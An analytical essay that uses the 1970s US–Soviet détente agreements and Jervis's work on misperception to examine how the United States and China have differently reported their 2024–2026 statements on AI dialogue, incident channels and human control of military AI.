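# How Rival Powers Misread Their Agreements: The Détente Record and US–China Commitments on AI Safety

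## The agreements of the 1970s and the ways an agreement can be misread

Two governments can sign the same text and hold different beliefs about what it obliges them to do. Rivals are especially prone to this because each has reasons to suspect the other, neither can observe the other's internal deliberations, and no court can settle what the words mean. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem for almost twenty years with the arms agreements and declarations they made from 1972 onward. Since 2024 the United States and China have made statements about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), including that people must keep control of it. The Soviet-American record is probably the fullest account of how promises between rivals go wrong and what sometimes prevents this.

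Most of that record begins with détente (French for "relaxation"), the easing of tension between the two superpowers in the 1970s. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger pursued it for the United States, and Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, pursued it for the Soviet Union. Both countries kept building weapons and backing opposite sides in other people's wars, but their leaders had come to think that a nuclear war would ruin both countries and that rules could contain at least part of the competition. Détente peaked in May 1972, when Nixon visited Moscow and the two governments signed four agreements within five days. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the period in December 1979, though several of the agreements outlived it.

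| Agreement | Signed | Subject | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (open to all states) | 10 April 1972 | Ban on making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspections; consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972 | Conduct of warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas | Reports through naval attachés; yearly review meeting |
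| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites each, at most 100 interceptors per site | National technical means; a consultative commission |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | Cap on launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means; the same commission |
| Basic Principles of Relations | 29 May 1972 | Restraint, and no seeking of advantage at the other's expense | None |
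| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War | 22 June 1973 | Conduct that lowers the risk of nuclear war | None beyond consultation |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 July 1974 | No underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976 | National technical means, chiefly seismometers |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | National technical means; the commission; an agreed data base |

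The agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) relied on "national technical means", the treaties' term for a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and other remote sensors, which it uses to check the other side's compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that satellites took the place of on-site inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, which gives the full ABM text, shows that each side also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission for questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The drafters evidently expected that one side would some day photograph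 something it could not interpret and would need a way to ask about it.

The Basic Principles had no such room. The twelve points in the American Presidency Project's *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"* (1972) include a promise that the two powers "will always exercise restraint" and a statement that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" are inconsistent with their aims. The drafters did not define restraint or advantage, or provide for checking either. Yet the two governments named this text, the loosest of these agreements, as their starting point in the preambles of both the 1973 agreement and SALT II.

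The legal status of these agreements was a poor guide to conduct. Neither side ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force only on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed, according to the Arms Control Association. A statement on AI may therefore still matter even though it is not legally binding.

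### Four ways to fall out over one sentence

To distinguish the terms, suppose governments A and B jointly announce that each "will test its most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them". Some months later, A learns that B's army is using a powerful model that nobody tested.

This may be a **misreading**, in which two parties interpret an agreement differently and at least one of them sincerely believes its own interpretation. A's officials took "releasing" to cover any use outside the laboratory that built the model. B's officials took it to mean sale to the public, so they will sincerely say that they have kept the pledge. A misreading can go unnoticed for years, until somebody acts on it.

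A **breach** is conduct that breaks an obligation both parties understood in the same way. If A and B agreed in the talks that "releasing" a model includes handing it to the army, B commits a breach by doing so, whether the generals defied the ministry or the ministry forgot to tell them about the agreement.

**Bad faith** means signing or interpreting an agreement with no intention of keeping it as the other side understands it. B's leaders would be acting in bad faith if they knew that A expected tests of military models and encouraged that belief, but had already told the army to carry on. They would also be acting in bad faith if they came up with the "public sale" reading only after A discovered the model. Bad faith can exist before anything has gone wrong, and a government that signed honestly can still commit a breach.

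In **deliberate ambiguity**, both sides know they read a phrase differently. Here the negotiators argued for a week about military models, then settled on "most advanced AI models" because both could accept it. Neither side intends to follow the other's preferred reading, but neither has deceived the other. Such a phrase can be worth having when the alternative is no agreement, but it becomes risky as time passes. The negotiators retire, a president tells the legislature that the pledge covers the army, and ten years later B's conduct looks like cheating to people who never knew about the disagreement.

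The Basic Principles may or may not be a case of this. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, Soviet officials drafted the text and the Americans accepted it without significant changes. *Superpower Diplomacy* describes the declaration as having "papered over" the conflicting interests at the heart of the rivalry, which suggests that someone knew of the conflict but does not establish that both sides did.

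### Why governments lean towards the hostile reading

A has to guess which of these it is seeing when it looks at B's untested model. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) still thought this error was more common than the opposite one, though he acknowledged many exceptions. His reasons apply to promises as well as to troop movements.

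People fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous. Jervis drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, whose subjects looked at playing cards with the colours of the suits reversed. They took longer to recognise a red spade than a normal card, and some at first mistook it for a normal one. Jervis did not think this was stupid, because a scientist who dropped a theory at every odd result would get nowhere, and anyone with grounds for thinking a state aggressive is right to be wary of its moves. He pointed out that Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his own hypothesis just as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's hypothesis happened to be correct. A vague promise between rivals is therefore very poor evidence for correcting a wrong opinion of the rival, because it can be read in almost any way.

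Governments also think their own intentions are obvious. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu River on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed China would not intervene because the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders blamed unremitting Chinese hostility. Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders rarely try to reconstruct a rival's view of the world, though one would expect every government to have an office for doing so.

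Jervis argued in 1968 that people who have spent a long time on a plan or a decision assume that their message about it will be as clear to the reader as it is to them. The reader can misunderstand even when both are on the same side and speak the same language. In his example, Washington warned General Short, in command at Pearl Harbor, in November 1941 to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short was mainly worried about sabotage and took the phrase to mean that.

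A third habit, which matters a good deal for AI, is that each side thinks the other is more united and disciplined than it is, because it sees the other's finished policy but not the quarrels that produced it. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa acted provocatively without orders, and officials in each capital tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders. In the same way, A will suspect a plan when B's army simply didn't know its instructions.

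Finally, crises and new weapons get more attention than kept promises, which can pass for non-events. American statesmen drew few inferences from Soviet willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, which ended the postwar occupation of Austria. One alarming photograph therefore outweighs a long run of compliance. Jervis thought that both superpowers could believe at the same moment that they were cooperating. His détente example was the months before the 1973 Middle East war, when Soviet leaders may have thought they were giving the consultation the Basic Principles called for, while the Americans heard threats.

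Suspicion is not always a mistake. Jervis contrasted the spiral of needless fear with the opposite case, in which an aggressor underestimates others' will to resist. He also warned that rising tension sometimes only reveals that two countries want incompatible things, as Japan and the United States did over China in the 1930s. Even when deceit is unlikely, suspicion can be the better choice. If being deceived would be ten times as bad for A as a needless quarrel, A does well to be suspicious unless honesty is more than ten times as likely as deceit. Conduct alone seldom settles whether suspicion is justified, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, as Jervis (2001) observed in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* Historians need archives to tell the two motives apart, and a government in the middle of a dispute does not have the other side's.

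He admitted in passing that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations, and he suspected that harmony owes more to routine and tightly constrained dealings than to accurate perception. That suspicion deserves more weight than he gave it. If he was right, the yearly meeting under the Incidents at Sea Agreement may have done more good than mutual understanding did.

### Three questions to ask

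When the archives are unavailable, three questions help distinguish an honest difference in interpretation from a dishonest one. They are a working tool made for this comparison and do not come from any treaty or scholar.

1. Did the two accounts of the agreement already differ at signing?
2. Did each side act on its own account from the start?
3. What did each side do when somebody pointed out the difference?

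Each government's account of the agreement at signing can be found in what it published at the time, including its report of the meeting, ministers' statements to the legislature and any interpretation it put on record. If B said on the day that the pledge concerned products on sale, it at least did not invent that defence later. If A and B gave matching accounts and B's changed after the army's model came to light, B needs to explain the change.

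A government's early conduct shows whether it believed its own reading of an agreement. A government that believed its reading would apply it to its rival as well as to itself. If B exempted its own army from testing and never complained about untested models in A's army, it applied its reading consistently. A government that reads the pledge narrowly for itself and broadly for its rival probably believes neither reading.

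When accused of a violation, officials who have honestly misread a text have reason to explain themselves, hand over information and try to agree on clearer wording, while officials acting in bad faith gain from delay and concealment. Anger is weak evidence either way, because people who think they have been falsely accused also get angry.

A patient cheat could pass all three by publishing a convenient reading at signing and sticking to it. Jervis's 1968 article illustrates the general difficulty. Before the German attack on Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians knew that German ships were moving and thought they were heading for the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted an invasion just as well. Observers could tell the two apart only where the routes diverged. Jervis advised governments to decide in advance what evidence would count against their own view. For A, that would mean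 writing down, before it signs, what it expects B to do under each reading of "releasing".

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Lessons from the 1970s apply best to the wording of agreements today and worst to checking compliance. Missile silos stay in place and satellites can count them, so SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited launchers. It also barred each side from enlarging a silo's volume by more than 32 percent. An AI model is a file that someone can copy a thousand times without changing anything visible from orbit, and a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are running. National technical means, such as satellites, did most of the verification in the 1970s but can do much less of it for AI. The nearest precedent is perhaps the ABM Treaty clause covering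 any missile, launcher or radar "tested in an ABM mode", because the negotiators were trying to limit what a device could do as well as how many existed. An AI testing pledge raises the same problem of limiting what a system can do.

During détente, the two superpowers owned their missiles and commanded the crews, so their leaders could keep a promise by giving an order. Today, private firms build most of the leading AI models in the United States and China, so either government may promise something it has no ready way to enforce. Its rival, with the habit Jervis described, may mistake one company's carelessness for state policy.

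The US–China relationship also differs from the US–Soviet one. Washington and Moscow negotiated SALT as rough nuclear equals and wrote "equality and equal security" into the preamble of SALT II. The United States and China have never signed a treaty limiting each other's arms. They also trade far more than the superpowers ever did, which makes each more able to hurt the other but also gives it more reason for restraint. They have some practice in discussing dangerous encounters. The Federation of American Scientists records that their defence ministries signed an agreement in January 1998 on consultation about military safety at sea. But American and Chinese officials have almost no earlier cases to draw on for AI, whereas a Soviet official who raised a doubt in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1980 had eight years of them. They also have less time to build up such cases, because AI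 developers replace their best models within months, while the ABM Treaty came up for review every five years.

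## Compare the two governments' accounts of what was agreed on AI

Washington and Beijing have no signed bilateral agreement on AI. Their leaders and officials have met several times since 2023, and after each meeting each government has given the public its own account, usually in a published summary called a readout. The White House also issues fact sheets that list results. During 2026, much of the American account has come from speeches and interviews by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the economic talks with China. Any comparison has to begin with these accounts because no one outside the meetings has the minutes.

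### How to put two readouts side by side

A reader can compare the two accounts by taking each government's own text, in its own language if possible, and sorting the sentences by speaker. Xinhua, China's state news agency, publishes the Chinese readouts. Its accounts of the September and November 2026 summits both begin with Xi Jinping's remarks, which fill most of the space, followed by a shorter summary of Donald Trump's remarks and then whatever the two leaders jointly agreed or confirmed. Only this last part is a claim about an agreement. A sentence from the first part is good evidence that Xi told Trump something, but not that Trump accepted it or was asked to.

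Then pair the sentences that deal with the same subject and mark every word that differs. Verbs matter ("agreed", "should", "will"), and so do dates, names and words that set the scope, such as "any" and "major". List separately any sentences that have no counterpart in the other account, because later disputes will probably start there.

The form and date of each account also matter. A fact sheet that several officials had time to check is better evidence of agreed wording than a minister's answer on television, though the minister may be accurately reporting what he heard.

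| Occasion | Washington's account | Beijing's account | Joint text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | Talks on AI risk; a complaint about Chinese misuse of AI | Talks on AI risk and governance; a complaint about American restrictions | No |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | No, but matching sentences |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Talks on "AI protocols", to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments on AI, with no stated agenda | No |
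| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange by November; a channel for SI incidents; a shared new name for AI | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November; a channel for AI incidents | No, but nearly matching sentences |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Agreement that humans take part in military decisions and that AI does not act autonomously in major military actions | Xi's view that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | No |

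### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Fudan University traces the AI dialogue to the November 2023 summit in San Francisco, where Joe Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the technology. The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, although technical agencies normally handle China's negotiations on AI governance. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator supported it. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation and treated AI as a matter of national security and technology governance. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the talks much as it had seen earlier climate talks, as a technical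 discussion that also helped sustain the wider relationship.

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is blunter about motives in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The two explanations fit together well, because a government that regards AI talks as one part of the general relationship will naturally use them to raise its main grievance. In 2024, China's main grievance was the American ban on selling it advanced chips.

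The statements that followed had the same split. Washington complained of Chinese misuse of AI, Beijing complained of American restrictions on Chinese AI, and neither announced a commitment. The Geneva talks therefore produced no agreement to misread. The two sides had misjudged the agenda instead, and each left with some reason to think the other had not come to talk seriously.

The two governments' accounts match only on the Lima meeting of November 2024, when Biden and Xi met on the sidelines of a Pacific summit. Each government reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, treats that statement as a product of the Geneva round, which Singer counts as a failure.

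The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves out the warning systems that inform that decision and every other kind of weapon. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed in May 2026 to build more detailed rules on the sentence, and he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. So even where the two governments' wording agrees, at least one well-placed Chinese reader takes it to allow a good deal of AI around the decision.

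### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments held no further formal talks on AI for two years. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the leaders agreed to resume them. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun reported "constructive exchanges" on AI and an agreement to hold a dialogue between the governments. He gave no agenda or date.

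aisafetychina reported that Bessent ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, along with trade and investment. He said the talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and he thought they could start within four to eight weeks.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described Guo's statement on 19 May as a confirmation of Bessent's earlier remarks. The statement confirmed that there would be a dialogue, but not Bessent's aim or timetable. The timetable slipped, and the first exchange that Chinese officials described as an AI dialogue took place on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the visit.

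The aim matters more because it affects open-source models, which Chinese experts care about. Non-state actors can most easily get a powerful model when its developer publishes it for anyone to download. Cai Cuihong, a scholar of AI governance at Fudan University, wrote on 14 May that AI security should not become an excuse for treating open-source models as a security matter, and that China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States alone defines. Cai does not speak for the government. Still, in May an American official could have believed that Beijing had agreed to help stop the spread of powerful models, and a Chinese official that it had agreed to a conversation, and each would have found support in their own side's statements.

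Both governments did use one broader phrase after the visit, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". It appears at the top of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and in an interview with Foreign Minister Wang Yi that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Wang followed the phrase with China's own explanation of what it means.

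### Washington, September 2026

On 7 September a reporter asked Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, about reports that the two countries would hold AI talks within weeks. She answered only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to Xinhua's report *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026). Thirteen days later Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and they discussed AI.

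The accounts of that Sunday differ in emphasis. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) presents AI as one of the two main subjects. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as economic consultations and mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. China's Foreign Ministry had led in Geneva, but by September 2026 the country's trade negotiators were handling AI, at least in part.

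Xi's state visit to Washington ran from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology as the summit closed, noted that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, and Beijing's texts followed on Saturday. One of these, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), has eleven lines, although its headline gives the number of outcomes as eight. The two lines on AI cover the dialogue, with its next round set for November, and the channel for AI-related incidents.

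ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Both governments report that the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", give a time for the next exchange, and announce "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They are unlikely to have written the same three sentences separately, so their negotiators had very probably settled a common draft, which each side then published in its own version.

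The White House wrote "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two titles probably refer to one body. The next exchange was to happen "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. A meeting on 20 October would therefore have met only the American wording, while one on 20 November would have met the Chinese wording but, on a strict reading, been too late for the American. Neither side is likely to accuse the other of cheating over this difference.

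According to the White House fact sheet, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but this does not appear among the outcomes Xinhua listed. Berkowitz (2026) reported the White House claim for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also carried it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" that same Saturday. Guo used the same term on Monday, when he told reporters that China was willing to keep talking through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's report for Japanese readers, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). If Beijing did agree to adopt the new name, its officials were not using it two days later. A more charitable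 guess is that the Chinese negotiators accepted that Washington would use its own term, and somebody in the White House wrote this up as an agreement to share it.

Human control also came up in Washington, but as a proposal from Xi. According to Xinhua's readout of the leaders' talks on 24 September, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to continue their AI dialogue, prevent misuse together and keep the technology under human control. According to the same readout, Trump called AI a matter that concerns the future of humanity and favoured more dialogue and cooperation. Neither the reprinted White House passages nor Xinhua's list of outcomes presents any of this as agreed by the two sides.

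ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. The American text was not much more detailed on AI. Berkowitz pointed out that it left unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a New York speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". Xinhua's reports of the September summit do not mention testing, so the American expectation on this point already went beyond what Beijing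 had announced.

The tone in Beijing was cooler. On 16 November, reporters asked Mao about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and whether it would affect the summit. According to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), she objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI and said only that the two sides were in communication about the summit.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the afternoon of 19 November, and Xinhua published the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), within hours. It devotes two long paragraphs to Xi's remarks. AI comes in the last sentence of the second, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. There Xi tells Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The paragraph on Trump's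 remarks mentions AI once, using the Chinese for "super intelligence", in a list of areas for cooperation that also includes farm products and energy.

The text then records that the two sides thought the meeting positive and constructive and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It contains nothing about weapons, armed forces or military decisions.

Bessent gave the American account on CNBC the next day, after he had flown home. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at some length, and in the course of the interview he describes the agreement in three ways:

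- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. Suppose a warship's defences detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for the crew. The first rule forbids this, unless setting the system to automatic an hour earlier counts as being involved. The second and third rules probably allow it, because stopping one missile is hardly a major action. Or suppose a general orders an offensive and leaves an AI system to choose several thousand targets. This satisfies the third rule, because a human launched the operation, but not the first. Whether it satisfies the second depends on what "autonomous" means. "Involved" could mean anything from approving each shot to receiving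 a summary afterwards, so even the strictest of Bessent's versions would need to be defined much more clearly before anyone could check compliance.

Any of them would also go well beyond Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that to military operations in general would be the largest commitment on AI that the two countries have made, and the only public source for it is an American official on television. The two accounts do not contradict each other, since a principle that AI should always be under human control presumably applies to the military too. But the American account describes a shared military rule, while the Chinese account describes a principle that Xi put to Trump.

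### Why Beijing's silence is not a denial

The record of 2026 gives several reasons to be cautious about concluding that Bessent made it up. Chinese spokesmen routinely say less than they know. Mao's answer on 7 September, for example, gave no hint of AI talks that were less than two weeks away. Beijing confirmed the May agreement four days after Trump had left, in reply to a question at a press conference. Chinese readouts also give most of their room to Xi's own positions, so a point that Trump raised and Xi accepted in a few words could easily be left out. Beijing would also be taking a risk if it publicly contradicted the Treasury secretary a month before another summit, and it risks very little by saying nothing.

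Beijing's silence on Bessent's wording does not mean it agreed. If Beijing never adopts that wording, the claim remains one government's interpretation, and an American complaint in 2028 that China had broken the Shenzhen agreement would rest on a television interview.

Bessent's record helps a little in judging how much weight to give the interview. In May he correctly said that a dialogue was coming, but he was wrong about when it would begin, and his account of its purpose had no Chinese support. In September both governments announced the incident channel he had worked on in New York. He has been reliable about whether an arrangement exists but less reliable about its content, and the Shenzhen claim is almost entirely about content.

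There are two likely explanations. Xi may have explicitly accepted a rule about military AI, which Xinhua left out. Or he may have repeated his general position on human control during a discussion of military matters, and the Americans misread it as agreement to a specific rule. The second seems somewhat more likely, because the Chinese text includes the general position and Bessent described the specific rule inconsistently.

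A later Chinese confirmation would change this assessment. The Reuters report quotes no Chinese official on the military point. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By then nine days had passed since the meeting, more than twice the delay in May. That counts slightly against Bessent's version, though the English-language press could well have missed a Chinese ministry's statement in Chinese. The better places to look are the action plan, once the two sides publish it, and the accounts of the next Trump–Xi meeting, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If either Chinese text uses "military" next to "human control", Bessent was probably right.

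### Did the November dialogue take place?

The only September promise with a date was the next exchange on AI. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, she told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, without naming it. Her answer fits the suggestion that the Foreign Ministry is no longer in charge of the subject. The reporter assumed the coming session would be the first, but both governments' September texts called it the "next", which makes sense only if New York was the first.

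The talks had still not happened on 17 November, judging by the title of EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. But neither the Chinese readout of 19 November nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview on the 20th mentions a session, though ten days of the month remained.

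It is unclear whether officials met in those ten days. They may have met quietly, counted a conversation on the sidelines of the summit as the exchange, or let the date pass. If they let it pass, each government missed a deadline it had published, and the American deadline, "by November", was the earlier one.

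## Test whether a shared principle hides two meanings

Washington and Beijing still have no joint text on AI. One would at least settle which words both leaders had accepted, but they could still disagree about what the words meant, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1970s. Four days after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles in 1972, the Soviet and American ambassadors to the United Nations asked the president of the Security Council to circulate the document officially (Malik and Bush, 1972, *Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*), so nobody could dispute the wording. But in October 1973 Nixon told Brezhnev that a step Brezhnev was considering would violate the agreement, while Soviet leaders thought they had just done what it required.

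### The Basic Principles in Moscow and in Washington

The quarrel was about a few phrases in the *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972), which the American Presidency Project reproduces. In point one, the two powers agreed to conduct their relations "on the basis of peaceful coexistence" and to respect each other's equality. In point two, they promised restraint and rejected seeking unilateral advantage "at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly". They also agreed that peaceful relations depended on each side recognising the other's security interests "based on the principle of equality". In point eleven, both gave up any claim to special rights in the world.

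Soviet leaders probably valued the word "equality" more than anything else in the document. They had backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, and had spent the next decade catching up. Now an American president had signed a statement that their security interests counted as much as America's. They took it as recognition of their right to help settle any major dispute, above all in the Middle East, near their southern border. In February 1973 Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and advised Brezhnev, put the Basic Principles first among the new agreements and treated them as a statement of international legal principles (*Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*).

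In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Kissinger described the document as a standard of conduct that the United States could use to judge Soviet behaviour and justify resisting violations. He did not think it had legal force. He and Nixon cared most about the sentence on unilateral advantage, which they took to forbid Moscow from exploiting wars and revolutions in poorer countries to gain allies at America's expense. Soviet leaders took the same sentence to forbid the United States from using its wealth and alliances to shut the Soviet Union out.

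Read literally, the sentence would have barred either power from winning over any country that leaned towards the other. Neither government can have meant that, so each gave the sentence a narrower meaning that mostly restricted the other side.

In Soviet doctrine since Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, "peaceful coexistence" had meant that states with different social systems would not go to war with each other, but that the class struggle would continue. That struggle included Moscow's help for movements of "national liberation" in Africa and Asia. The phrase sounds like a promise to live and let live, but American governments had long avoided it because of its Soviet meaning. At a dinner for Fidel Castro in June 1972, less than a month after the signing, Brezhnev said openly that the ideological struggle would go on and might well intensify.

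### October 1973

A second agreement followed on 22 June 1973. Brezhnev had wanted the superpowers to renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. The Americans thought this would frighten their European allies, whose defence depended on the threat of an American nuclear response, and they spent a year persuading him to accept something weaker. Article II of the *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1973) commits each side to refrain from threatening or using force where this might endanger international peace. Article IV requires them to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if there seems to be a risk of nuclear war. Article VI exempts self-defence and existing obligations to allies.

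The exemptions were wide enough to cover most of what either power was likely to do in a crisis. The State Department's introduction to the text, *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973), stresses the duty to consult and the protection for alliances. Kissinger later called the agreement "marginally useful", according to Wikipedia's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*. At the same summit, the two leaders adopted principles for the next arms talks. These repeated the sentence on unilateral advantage, a term the two sides had left undefined for a year, alongside a reference to "equal security interests" (United Nations Treaty Series).

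On the night after the signing, at Nixon's house in California, Brezhnev argued for hours that he and Nixon should settle the terms of a Middle East peace, and warned that war might break out if they didn't. Nixon and Kissinger thought he was trying to bully them.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and flown their advisers' families out, but they did not tell Washington. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets had broken their promise to prevent dangerous situations from developing. In Moscow's view, Brezhnev had given his warning in June, and no clause obliged him to hand an ally's war plans to that ally's enemy. The Soviet Union then began flying in weapons, and the United States followed.

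The worst moment came after a ceasefire on 22 October. Israeli troops kept advancing and surrounded an Egyptian army. On 24 October Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American forces go to Egypt together to enforce the truce, and added that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider acting alone. That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces. Nixon's reply, which reached Moscow hours later, warned that unilateral Soviet action would violate both the 1972 principles and Article II.

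Each government could support its complaint from the text. The Americans thought Moscow had promised not to threaten force, and that the last paragraph of Brezhnev's letter was a threat. Soviet leaders thought Washington had promised to consult them as equals, yet it had answered a proposal for joint action with a nuclear alert before replying to the letter.

### Angola, 1975–76

Portugal had promised Angola independence by 11 November 1975, and three armed movements were fighting over who would take power. The Soviet Union armed one of them, the MPLA. In January 1975 the United States gave a rival movement $300,000 for political work, and that summer it began secretly supplying weapons. South African troops invaded in October to stop the MPLA, and Cuban combat troops arrived in November to save it. The US Senate voted in December to cut off the American money, and the House of Representatives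 followed in January. By the spring of 1976 tens of thousands of Cubans were in the country and the MPLA had won.

Kissinger accused Moscow of breaking the 1972 principles. He thought it had promised not to turn a local war into a strategic gain, least of all with foreign troops. At the Communist Party congress in February 1976, Brezhnev in effect replied that détente did not and could not change the laws of class struggle. He thought Washington had promised to avoid war with the Soviet Union and treat it as an equal, and he did not think he had promised to abandon his friends in Africa. By the Soviet account, the Americans and South Africans had broken the promise in point three to protect countries from outside interference.

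Washington also assumed that the Cubans were following Soviet orders. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who worked in Cuban archives, concluded in *Conflicting Missions* (2002) that Castro decided to send the troops without asking Moscow. Washington had made the mistake Jervis described of thinking the other side is better coordinated than it is.

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford said he no longer used the word "détente". That same month Egypt, which had been Moscow's most important Arab ally, cancelled its treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union after two years of American efforts to win it over. Egypt was a much larger gain than Angola, but Kissinger did not regard winning it as unilateral advantage.

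### Would clearer wording have helped?

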